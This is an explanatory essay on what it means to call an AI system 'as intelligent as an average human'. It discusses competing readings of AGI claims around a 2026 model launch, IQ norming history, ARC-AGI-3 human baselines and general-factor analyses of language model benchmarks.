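# What "as intelligent as an average human" means for AI systems that never grew up as humans do

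## What the phrase claims

Researchers and companies use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI system that can do most or all of the mental work people do. News reports often describe it as a machine as intelligent as a human. In September 2026, two industry leaders said it had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reported that he also credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems on which OpenAI had trained Astra.

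Brockman hedged more than Huang did. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "blurry" and guessed that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials. When reporters asked whether the company was declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this answer as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term.

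On September 10 the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had "specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI" and that no generally accepted test exists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had responded to Huang within hours, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, listed the questions left unanswered: which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools and memory.

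The phrase "as intelligent as an average human" narrows the comparison a little by choosing the average. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that companies' own definitions leave open whether the machine has to match the best human at each task, a human picked at random, or an average over all humanity. Choosing the average still leaves open what the machine and the average person are supposed to have in common, and people use the phrase to mean at least four different things.

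### Four readings

On the **task reading**, the machine gets the same results as an ordinary person on some set of tasks, regardless of how it gets them. For example, a clerk and a program might process the same expense claims and produce equally good forms. Much of the published evidence on Astra is of this sort. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes a task. This success rate can be compared with human performance only if people have been given the same tasks.

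On the **rank reading**, the phrase means that a machine's score falls in the middle of the scores of a group of people who took the same test. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework *Levels of AGI* ranks systems this way. Its "competent" level requires a system to do better than half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A rank depends on who else took the test, so a program that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly may rank in the middle of one group and near the bottom of another.

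On the **learning reading**, the phrase means that the machine picks up new things as readily as an ordinary person does, from a similar amount of practice. A person learning a card game can play passably after a few rounds. A program that needed a million rounds may beat her every time and still be the worse learner. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, applies this standard to machines. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do.

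The **kind reading** is about the sort of mind the machine has. A chatbot's replies to a grieving widower could match a good friend's word for word and still leave him unsure whether it understands grief. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" are really asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Researchers have long made the same distinction. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether they depend only on outcomes or also require human-like processes, such as consciousness or abilities modelled on those of children.

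The readings can give different answers even in ordinary cases. A pocket calculator satisfies the task reading for arithmetic but none of the other readings. An eight-year-old is a superb learner with a fully human kind of mind, but would do badly at most office jobs and rank low among adults on most tests. So two people may agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is as intelligent as an average human, because they use different readings.

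### Which reading the definitions use

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the task reading, with tasks selected by their economic value. Business Standard notes that the definition requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing each step. In 2005, before OpenAI existed, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an employer hires an agent for a job without knowing that it is an AI. He places the decisive point where agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money in them. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published by Notes from the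 Circus, cites documents from The Information according to which OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

There are good reasons to define AGI by economic work. Employers and governments care about work, someone could in principle check a system against a list of occupations, and the definition requires no theory of intelligence. But it is a poor guide to the average human. Most people cannot fill teeth or rewire a house, and a system that outperformed the average person at dentistry would still be dangerous to patients. The natural comparison for skilled work is with people who do it for a living, so the economic definition sets a much higher standard than the phrase "as intelligent as an average human" suggests.

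Critics also question the use of economic value itself. Johnson asks why it should mark the threshold of general intelligence when it depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The essay in Notes from the Circus adds that a thing's value depends on how much people want it, so its value can rise or fall while the thing itself stays the same. If wages in childcare doubled, for example, childcare would make up more of the economy's valuable work, and a system unable to mind a toddler would be further from AGI without having changed. The definition therefore seems to measure something useful about labour but rather little about minds.

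Google defines AGI as a system at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which is the task reading again without physical work. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests for AI systems, looks for machines that can acquire new skills as efficiently as a human, which is the learning reading. It did not call Astra AGI even after the model's record score on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Forecasting panels that ask experts when AGI will come tend to use a rank among professionals in an occupation instead of among people at large. OpenAI also has a second definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", which fits almost any of the readings.

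Ben Goertzel, an early user of Astra who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster. Under the economic definition, that speed counts for a great deal because it lets one person get more done, but it has no bearing on whether Astra learns as a person does.

### What forms a person and what forms a model

The phrase compares AI systems with humans, whose minds are formed after conception by **developmental experience**. This consists of bodily growth, sensing and acting in the world, and learning from other people. The brain and body grow together for about two decades. An infant learns what its own movements do by kicking, grasping and dropping things. Other people are with it nearly all the time, feeding it, talking to it, naming things and forbidding things. In practice these processes overlap. For example, a child often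 learns the word "hot" from an alarmed adult while reaching toward a stove.

A current AI system begins as a large network of adjustable numbers. In **pretraining**, the first and largest stage, the network predicts the next word in vast amounts of text, and a program compares each prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. As Musser explains, predicting well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Next comes **reinforcement learning**, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the new model to investment in both stages and in alignment, the work of making a model act as its developers and users intend.

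After training, the numbers in the network normally stay fixed. In a given conversation, the model relies on the instructions, documents and tools it is given, and on notes it has written for itself. The surrounding software, or **harness**, passes all this to the model and carries out its actions. Brockman told Stratechery that such notes go "unreasonably far" as a form of memory. He considers it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its network or by consulting a scratchpad, so long as it can learn and adapt to what a user needs. That view is defensible on the task reading, but it is one of the main points in dispute on the learning reading.

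Developers now train models on images and video as well as text, and some on robot data, so it is out of date to describe these systems as minds that have only ever read. The RT-X models learned from recordings of many different robots at work, and in January 2024 the company Figure AI showed a humanoid robot that had learned to use a coffee machine from video demonstrations. Brockman traces Astra's skill with computers to a 2015 plan to train an AI on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse. He would not discuss Astra's internal details, so readers cannot tell from the interview how much video or robot data, if any, it was trained on.

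Brockman also recalled Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and educate it with rewards and punishments. Reinforcement learning resembles this, and in it the model's actions affect what it encounters next, as a child's do. But a child spends years handling things and being corrected before it reads its first book, whereas a model first trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and only then starts to act and receive rewards.

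### What a score stands for

A **construct** is the attribute that a tester wants to measure, as distinct from the score. A teacher who gives a spelling test wants to know how well a child spells, but she learns little about that from a perfect score if the child has memorised the twenty words on the list. Psychologists have had trouble defining the construct of intelligence for a century. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test", offering this as a narrow starting point for discussing the tests. Johnson rejects the claims about Astra on similar grounds, because she sees no definition or construct stable enough to judge them by.

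**Competence** is what a system is able to do, and **performance** is what it does under particular conditions. A good pianist sounds bad on a piano with broken keys. The same Astra model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that let it keep its reasoning from move to move. Neither score should be taken directly as a measure of the model's competence.

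### How experience might matter

People who say a machine cannot be as intelligent as a human because it never grew up may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

A **constitutive** claim is that experience is part of what intelligence is, just as having served is part of what it means to be a war veteran. A novelist may know more about a campaign than the soldiers who fought in it, and could pass for one of them at a reunion, but he is not a veteran, because he did not serve. If intelligence is like that, no test result could count in a machine's favour, and the argument has to be about the concept of intelligence.

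The **causal** claim is that experience produces intelligence, as a childhood in Lyon produces fluent French. Hardly anybody disputes the mild form of this claim for humans. The strong form is that nothing else can produce intelligence. A single machine that had the ability without the upbringing would refute it, just as people who become fluent through evening classes show that fluent French doesn't require a childhood in Lyon.

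An **evidential** claim concerns what we may infer from a test. A driving examiner watches a candidate for perhaps forty minutes on a few local roads, but the licence also covers motorways, snow and children running into the road. This works because the candidate has spent at least sixteen or seventeen years seeing, moving and avoiding obstacles. The examiner can take those skills for granted in a person, but not in a machine, even one that drove flawlessly throughout the test.

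Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He made this prediction a few days after the release and had no test result to report. If he is right, Astra's scores in advanced mathematics do not come with the everyday abilities we would assume in a person with the same scores. Someone who holds strictly to the task reading can accept this, provided those abilities are not on the list of tasks. Anyone who concludes from Astra's test scores that it is "as intelligent as an average human" is assuming that the everyday abilities come with the scores, which Walsh doubts.

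## Who the average human is

A machine's rank on a test depends on who else took it, so anyone who compares a machine with the average human needs a **norm group**, the sample of people whose results define what counts as average. Psychologists have been choosing norm groups for more than a century, and they encountered most of the difficulties in doing so long before anyone tested a chatbot.

### How average became a number

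In 1904 the French government set up a commission on schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Alfred Binet, a psychologist on the commission, and the physician Théodore Simon developed a set of short tasks for identifying such children. In the 1908 version, they assigned each task to the age at which most ordinary children could do it. A five-year-old, for example, had to copy a square and count four coins. A child who managed the tasks for seven-year-olds but not those for eight-year-olds had a **mental age** of seven, whatever her actual age.

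A two-year lag in mental age matters more at age five than at twelve, so the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide mental age by actual age. A five-year-old with a mental age of three gets 0.6, and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten gets 0.83. Lewis Terman of Stanford University, who published an American version of Binet's test in 1916, multiplied the ratio by 100 and called the result the intelligence quotient, or IQ.

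The ratio does not work for adults. Mental age stops rising in the teens, so if a woman did equally well on the test at 20 and at 50, her IQ would fall by 60 per cent. Terman avoided this by using 16 as the age of every adult. American army psychologists tested about 1.7 million men during the First World War and reported that the average white recruit had a mental age of about 13. Popular writers concluded that the average American had the mind of a child. The journalist Walter Lippmann replied in *The New Republic* in 1922 that the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult. More likely, Terman, who had worked with a small sample of Californians, had set the adult standard too high.

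David Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, dropped mental age from the adult test he published in 1939. His **deviation IQ** compares each person with others of about the same age. In its modern form it is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, both come from the norm group. Suppose the forty-year-olds in the norm group average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. A forty-year-old who scores 60 then has an IQ of 115, which puts her ahead of about 84 per cent of her age group if the scores follow the usual bell curve. Someone who scores 50 has an IQ of exactly 100. The average is 100 by construction. If everybody became twice as good at the test and the publisher tested a new norm group, the average would still be 100.

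An IQ is a **norm-referenced** score, because it gives a person's position among other people. A **criterion-referenced** score measures what the test-taker can do. For example, a swimming pool might require its lifeguards to swim 200 metres in five minutes, regardless of how many other applicants can. Most published results for AI systems are criterion-referenced, such as the percentage of a set of tasks that a model completed.

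### Why the average moves

More schooling raises a population's average IQ score. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Because children who do well on tests also tend to stay in school longer, it included only studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from that tendency. Some compared people just too old to be affected by a rise in the school-leaving age with people just young enough to be affected. Others compared children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. An extra year of schooling raised scores by roughly one to five IQ points, depending on the study design. It is unclear from the data whether these gains add up from year to year, but if they do, two populations four years of schooling apart could differ by ten points or more.

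The mean also shifts between generations. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), James Flynn collected studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer IQ test. They usually got a higher IQ on the older one, which meant that the earlier norm group had performed worse. Flynn estimated that Americans gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, about three points a decade. An average American of 1978 would therefore have had an IQ of about 114 by the standards of 1932. This rise, now known as the Flynn effect, can reverse. In *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that the scores of Norwegian conscripts fell among men born after the mid-1970s. They saw the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, so changes in which families had children cannot explain it.

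In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan (2010) cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96 per cent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12 per cent of the world's population. They called these people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argued that they are often unusual. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion, so a psychologist who had tested only undergraduates would have mistaken the illusion for a universal feature of human eyesight.

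Publishers of IQ tests now match their norm groups to a national census on age, sex, education and region, and draw new groups every decade or two. This gives a respectable average for, say, Americans in a particular year. But the phrase "average human" doesn't specify a country or year, and the choice of these can easily change the result by ten IQ points.

### Average on each ability and average on all of them

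Even with a perfect norm group, "average human" could mean the average score on each ability or a person who is average on all abilities. Gilbert Daniels, a researcher for the United States Air Force, used measurements of 4,063 airmen to show how much these can differ. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), he took ten body measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as approximately average on each if he fell within a band around the mean. About a quarter of the men, 1,055, were average in height. Of these, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of those also had average sleeve length. Three men remained after eight measurements, and none after all ten.

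If the ten measurements had been unrelated and each band had held a quarter of the men, the chance of finding even one man within all ten bands among 4,063 would have been well under one in a hundred. Body measurements are somewhat correlated, since tall men tend to have long arms, and this makes such a man more likely, but Daniels still found none.

Scores on different mental tests are also somewhat correlated. Suppose that "average" means being in the middle 30 per cent on an ability. If ten abilities were unrelated, about six people in a million would be average on all of them, and if they were perfectly correlated, 30 per cent would be. The real figure is somewhere in between, and Daniels's findings on airmen are a reason to expect it to be small. Even if it makes sense to add such abilities up, someone with an average total may have a large vocabulary and a poor memory for faces.

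The average person's scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial puzzles are uneven, so a machine that scored at the human mean on all of them would resemble very few people. Uneven scores alone therefore don't set a machine apart from the average person. The comparison has to be about how uneven the machine's scores are, and on which abilities.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of 135 games without instructions. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of them. A reader could easily take this to mean that an ordinary person would solve them all.

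ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind the claim. The foundation tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. They varied in age, education, income and occupation, but ARC Prize did not try to match them to any population. Each received about $130, plus $5 for every environment solved. They saw each environment once, with a single attempt at solving it, and heard nothing about AI. Around ten people tried each environment, and it counted as solvable if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize revised or removed environments that proved too hard, so the figure of 100 per cent follows from the rule used to select them.

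The rule is also lenient. A game that only one person in five can solve has about a 62 per cent chance of being included, because that is how often a panel of ten will contain two or more solvers.

ARC Prize lists how many people tried each of its 25 public environments and how many succeeded. In total, there were 342 attempts and 145 successes, a rate of 42 per cent. One environment, lp85, accounts for 54 of the attempts because it was part of an early preview, according to a note in traeai's copy of the table. Without lp85, the rate is 45 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest environment solved it, while only two of 14 solved the hardest. In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half of those who tried succeeded.

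Many of the failures were near misses. In the hardest game, which has nine levels, four people stopped after completing eight. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants attempted about nine games a session, which leaves about ten minutes for each. Some may have run out of time, or decided that $5 was not worth the trouble. The 42 per cent comes from one afternoon's session, and these people might well have done better with longer to play.

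#### From the second-best player to the median finisher

A machine's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs as well as on how far it gets. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rules of March 2026. For each level, ARC Prize compared the machine with a **human baseline**, the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. It divided the baseline by the machine's number of actions and squared the result, so a machine that took 100 actions where the person took 10 scored 1 per cent. No level could count for more than 100 per cent, and later levels carried more weight.

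ARC Prize later changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score to 115 per cent. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice put the lowest number of actions out of reach, however well somebody played afterwards. With a near-record performance as the baseline, that bad luck could dominate the score. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still finish below 100 per cent. Both changes seem sensible, and ARC Prize reported that together they raised scores by only half a percentage point.

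ARC Prize's "median player" is the median "among players who completed" the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 50 and 80 actions. The old baseline would be 30 and the new one is 40, halfway between the two middle finishers. A machine that takes 60 actions scores 25 per cent under the old baseline and 44 per cent under the new one. But only two of the ten people, the top fifth of those who tried, completed the level in 40 actions or fewer. On an easy opening level that nearly everyone completes, the median finisher is close to an ordinary player. On the hard late levels, which count most towards the score, the median finisher is further above an ordinary player.

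In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize credited GPT-6 Astra with "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark." He was comparing it with this median finisher, so a system at parity does better than most of the people who tried the harder levels.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average participant would score 48 per cent by the same rules. This score measures action efficiency and gives people credit for the levels they completed before getting stuck, so it isn't a completion rate. OpenAI had a reason to welcome a low human figure, since its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with two settings changed. Even so, the estimate is plausible given how many attempts failed. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol with the better settings was about ten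 points below the average tester, compared with about sixty points below a perfect score.

In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" close to p-hacking, meaning that the testers chose their analysis to get the result they wanted. Humans score 100 per cent only because of how ARC Prize defined the baseline, and momom2 is right about that. The accusation of p-hacking is harder to sustain, because ARC Prize released the step-by-step records from which anyone can work out the less flattering figures. ARC Prize also has a reasonable use for the 100 per cent figure. If a couple of untrained people can solve a game in ten minutes, a machine that can't solve it lacks something that some people have. But the figure doesn't show how well the average human does.

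The earlier test ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, is easy to misread in the same way. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of the test's 120 semi-private tasks solved it, which puts average human performance at 53 per cent or lower. The post adds that ARC Prize's technical report gives few details about who the 407 participants were.

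### Which people researchers choose

By the standards of the field, ARC Prize's human data are good. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies for *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and found that many relied on small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. In some, the people and the models had not answered the same questions. Many gave no margin of error for the human result, which is a serious omission when the sample is small. If 20 people average 60 per cent on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true average could plausibly be from about 51 to 69 per cent. A model's score of 65 per cent would then be weak evidence that it had passed the average human. Wei and colleagues ask researchers to say which population they mean to describe and to recruit from it.

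Other researchers deliberately exclude the general public. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, measures AI systems against skilled adults, meaning people who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is "competent" if it reaches the median of that group, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. A lower level, "emerging", covers systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

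There is a good argument for this choice. If the norm group for writing Korean were all of humanity, the median person would score zero, and a program that knew a single sentence would score above the median. But the choice sets a much higher standard for rare skills. Suppose that one adult in twenty can write computer programs. A system at the median of those who can is ahead of about 97.5 per cent of all adults, yet it counts as only competent under the framework. An average human is skilled at only a few things, so she would be competent or better at a few of the framework's tasks and emerging at nearly all the others, and no single level would describe her.

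### An average for the whole world

Nobody has given a broad set of mental tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to estimate what such a sample would score. They want to replace statements like "better than humans on this benchmark" with a position on a scale for each ability, where every level stands for a known share of the world's population. The difficulty of a test question, or item, is

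L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly under exam conditions and B is the base of the scale. In other words, L is the power to which B must be raised to give 1/p. With a base of 10, an item that everyone can answer has difficulty 0, one that a tenth of humanity can answer has difficulty 1, and one that a hundredth can answer has difficulty 2.

If 4 per cent of the world's people would correctly answer a question about compound interest, p is 0.04 and 1/p is 25. The question's difficulty is then 1.4 in base 10, or exactly 2 in base 5, because 5 squared is 25. A question that half of humanity can answer has a difficulty of only 0.3 in base 10. The average human is therefore near the bottom of the scale, most of which distinguishes rare performances from even rarer ones.

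The method combines the two kinds of score. It starts from ADeLe, a set of published rubrics for rating how much an item demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from level 0 to level 5. These ratings are criterion-referenced because they describe the item regardless of who can answer it. To relate the levels to the population, Romero and colleagues took text-only items with known human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public-domain reasoning test ICAR, and a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. For each item, they gave a language model the question, the answer, a description of the people who had taken it and the share who got it right. They then asked the model to estimate the share for the whole world, allowing for age, access to schooling, forgetting after school, language and health.

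The original rubrics assumed a base of 10 for every ability, so each step up in level would cut the number of people who succeed to a tenth. The fitted bases were instead about 5.1 for knowledge, 6.7 for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), 17 for attention and 32 for volume (how much material an item contains). If everyone can manage level 0, a machine rated at level 3 in both knowledge and volume has reached a level that roughly one person in 130 reaches in knowledge, but only one in 33,000 reaches in volume.

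The base was close to 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning, meaning the estimated share of people who succeeded hardly fell as the rated level rose. The slope was negative for the items that depend most on understanding other people's minds, probably because there were so few items at the higher levels. For these abilities, the levels don't yet distinguish an average person from an exceptional one.

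The main weakness is that all the world figures are a language model's estimates. Romero and colleagues could not check them against the world, so they tested a smaller extrapolation, from a subgroup such as women or younger participants to everyone who took the same test. This worked well on ICAR, where the five language models they tried were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and their estimates correlated with the true rates at above 0.92. Using the subgroup's own rate with no adjustment gave an average error of about 7 points.

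On TIMSS, which covers schoolchildren in dozens of countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates. The unadjusted subgroup rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so by that measure the language models made the estimates worse. Errors of this size distort difficulty most on hard items. If the true share is 20 per cent and the estimate is 6, the difficulty on a base-10 log scale comes out as 1.2 instead of 0.7, which is half a level too high.

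Romero and colleagues expect better models and better data to close the gap. But TIMSS is much closer than ICAR to their task, and even there the subgroup was part of the group whose results the model had to estimate. They also report that errors grew with cultural distance and that language models lean towards Western and English-speaking norms. Most people live outside those norms, and many left school early or never went. If a model wrongly estimates how a fifty-year-old farmer in Niger would do on a question written for fifteen-year-olds in wealthy countries, the error stays in the scale because there is no answer from her to correct it.

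## Whether different minds can be ranked on one scale

Romero and colleagues give each ability its own scale, so a machine could be far above the average human in knowledge and below the average human in attention. To call the two equally intelligent, we have to combine their positions on these scales into one. Psychologists have combined people's test scores in this way for over a century. It works fairly well because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, but that pattern may not hold when we compare people with machines.

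### Why one number works for people

Children who know many words also tend to be better than average at arithmetic, puzzles and repeating strings of digits. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported such correlations in 1904, and researchers have since found them in almost every set of mental tests, across many cultures. Psychologists call this pattern the **positive manifold**. Spearman summarised it with a **general factor**, or **g**. A person's g score is a sum of their test scores, weighted to capture as much of the difference among people as possible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that g usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of these differences, which leaves about half for particular abilities.

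Because people's scores on different tests correlate, the choice of tests and weights matters little. Krakauer cites research in which the g scores from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Someone who ranks high on a vocabulary-heavy test will usually rank high on a puzzle-heavy one, so an employer who knows a candidate's total score also knows something about abilities the test didn't measure.

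In this tradition, "general" describes how scores correlate, regardless of how high they are. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac point out in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) that g, the general factor, appears among people of low ability as well as high, whereas computer scientists usually use "general intelligence" to mean a level of ability. A group of weak programs would have a strong general factor if their scores on different tests were strongly correlated.

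### What might cause the correlations

Spearman thought that all mental tests draw on one thing, which he called mental energy. Later researchers proposed that this thing is faster processing, more efficient nerve cells or a particular network in the brain. If any of them is right, g measures a real quantity in the head, much as horsepower does in a car.

Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that the same correlations can arise with no common cause. In their model, abilities help each other grow during development. A child with a large vocabulary follows the teacher's explanation of fractions more easily, and a child who reasons well can guess more new words from context. *A complex network framework to model cognition* (2018) compares the model to an ecosystem in which the species mostly cooperate, since its equations come from the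 study of animal populations. Each ability grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ its speed of growth, Kᵢ the limit it would reach alone and Mᵢⱼ the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose there are just two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, and M is 0.5 in both directions. A child whose limits are both 10 ends up at 20 in each ability. If her limit for reasoning were 14 instead, she would end up at about 25.3 in reasoning and 22.7 in vocabulary, even though her limit for vocabulary stayed the same. In a population where the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the adult abilities would correlate at 0.8. If M were 0.1, they would correlate at about 0.2.

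There is some direct evidence for this kind of growth. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested several hundred teenagers and young adults twice. Those who began with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A single cause that was itself still growing might produce a similar pattern, so the question remains open. Godfrey Thomson suggested another explanation in 1916. If every test draws on many small mental processes, two tests will correlate because they share some of those processes.

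If Spearman was right, a machine might have some amount of the general resource, and a few good tests could roughly measure it. But the tests would work only if the machine's scores depended on the same resource as a person's, and no theory of nerve cells gives a reason to expect that. If van der Maas and colleagues are right, the correlations arise because a child's abilities strengthen each other over years of development. A machine without such a history could have an excellent vocabulary and reason very poorly. Abilities may also strengthen each other during pretraining, since a network that has learned grammar can probably learn more from a mathematics textbook. But pretraining needn't link the same abilities as childhood does, or link them as strongly.

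### The general factor in language models

Researchers have run the same analysis on language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Kearns (2026) reviews the early attempts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but the sample was small and the statistical fit was poor. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found one factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the differences in scores. They preferred to call this factor achievement, because the benchmarks mostly seemed to test acquired knowledge.

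Most later work has also found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The group's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest component captured about half of the variation in the underlying scores. A separate Epoch AI analysis found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its coding scores almost as well as it predicts its scores on other mathematics benchmarks.

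These percentages partly reflect which models the researchers included. In a sample of cars built between 1920 and 2020, speed, braking, comfort and reliability would all correlate strongly, and the general factor would reflect little more than the year of manufacture. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer measured the effect for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the raw scores, and for 77 per cent after he removed the trend over time. It accounted for 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, so this is at most a hint that models are becoming more specialised.

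Kearns suspects that the general factor is often a proxy for a model's size. Larger models do better at most tasks, and when he included size in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared. But size can't fully explain the general factor, because it explained only about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor. Kearns also doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense, because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and each new model is an attempt to improve on the last.

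Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The second-largest component in Epoch AI's data, which Epoch AI calls only borderline significant, is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it because they were good at operating computers and long tasks, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's work on coding agents had apparently not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

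A factor that ranks models may not rank models and people together. Many models from 2023 and 2024 did better than ordinary adults on graduate-level science questions and much worse on simple visual puzzles. Suppose every person scores 40 points higher on puzzles than on science, and every model scores 40 points lower. The two scores then correlate perfectly within each group, so a single number is enough to describe each person or model relative to others in the same group. But a person and a model with the same science score are 80 points apart on puzzles, and neither group's analysis can show which of them is more intelligent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, asks that "more intelligent" mean the same thing whether we compare people or machines, and separate general factors for the two groups do not meet that condition.

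### Four abilities and three answers

A machine could score at the 99th percentile of adults in factual knowledge and arithmetic, the 20th in reading floor plans and the 5th in remembering last week's instructions, while a person scores at the 50th in all four.

| How the scores are combined | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55.75 | 50 |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 | 29.8 | 50 |
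| The weakest ability decides | 5 | 50 |

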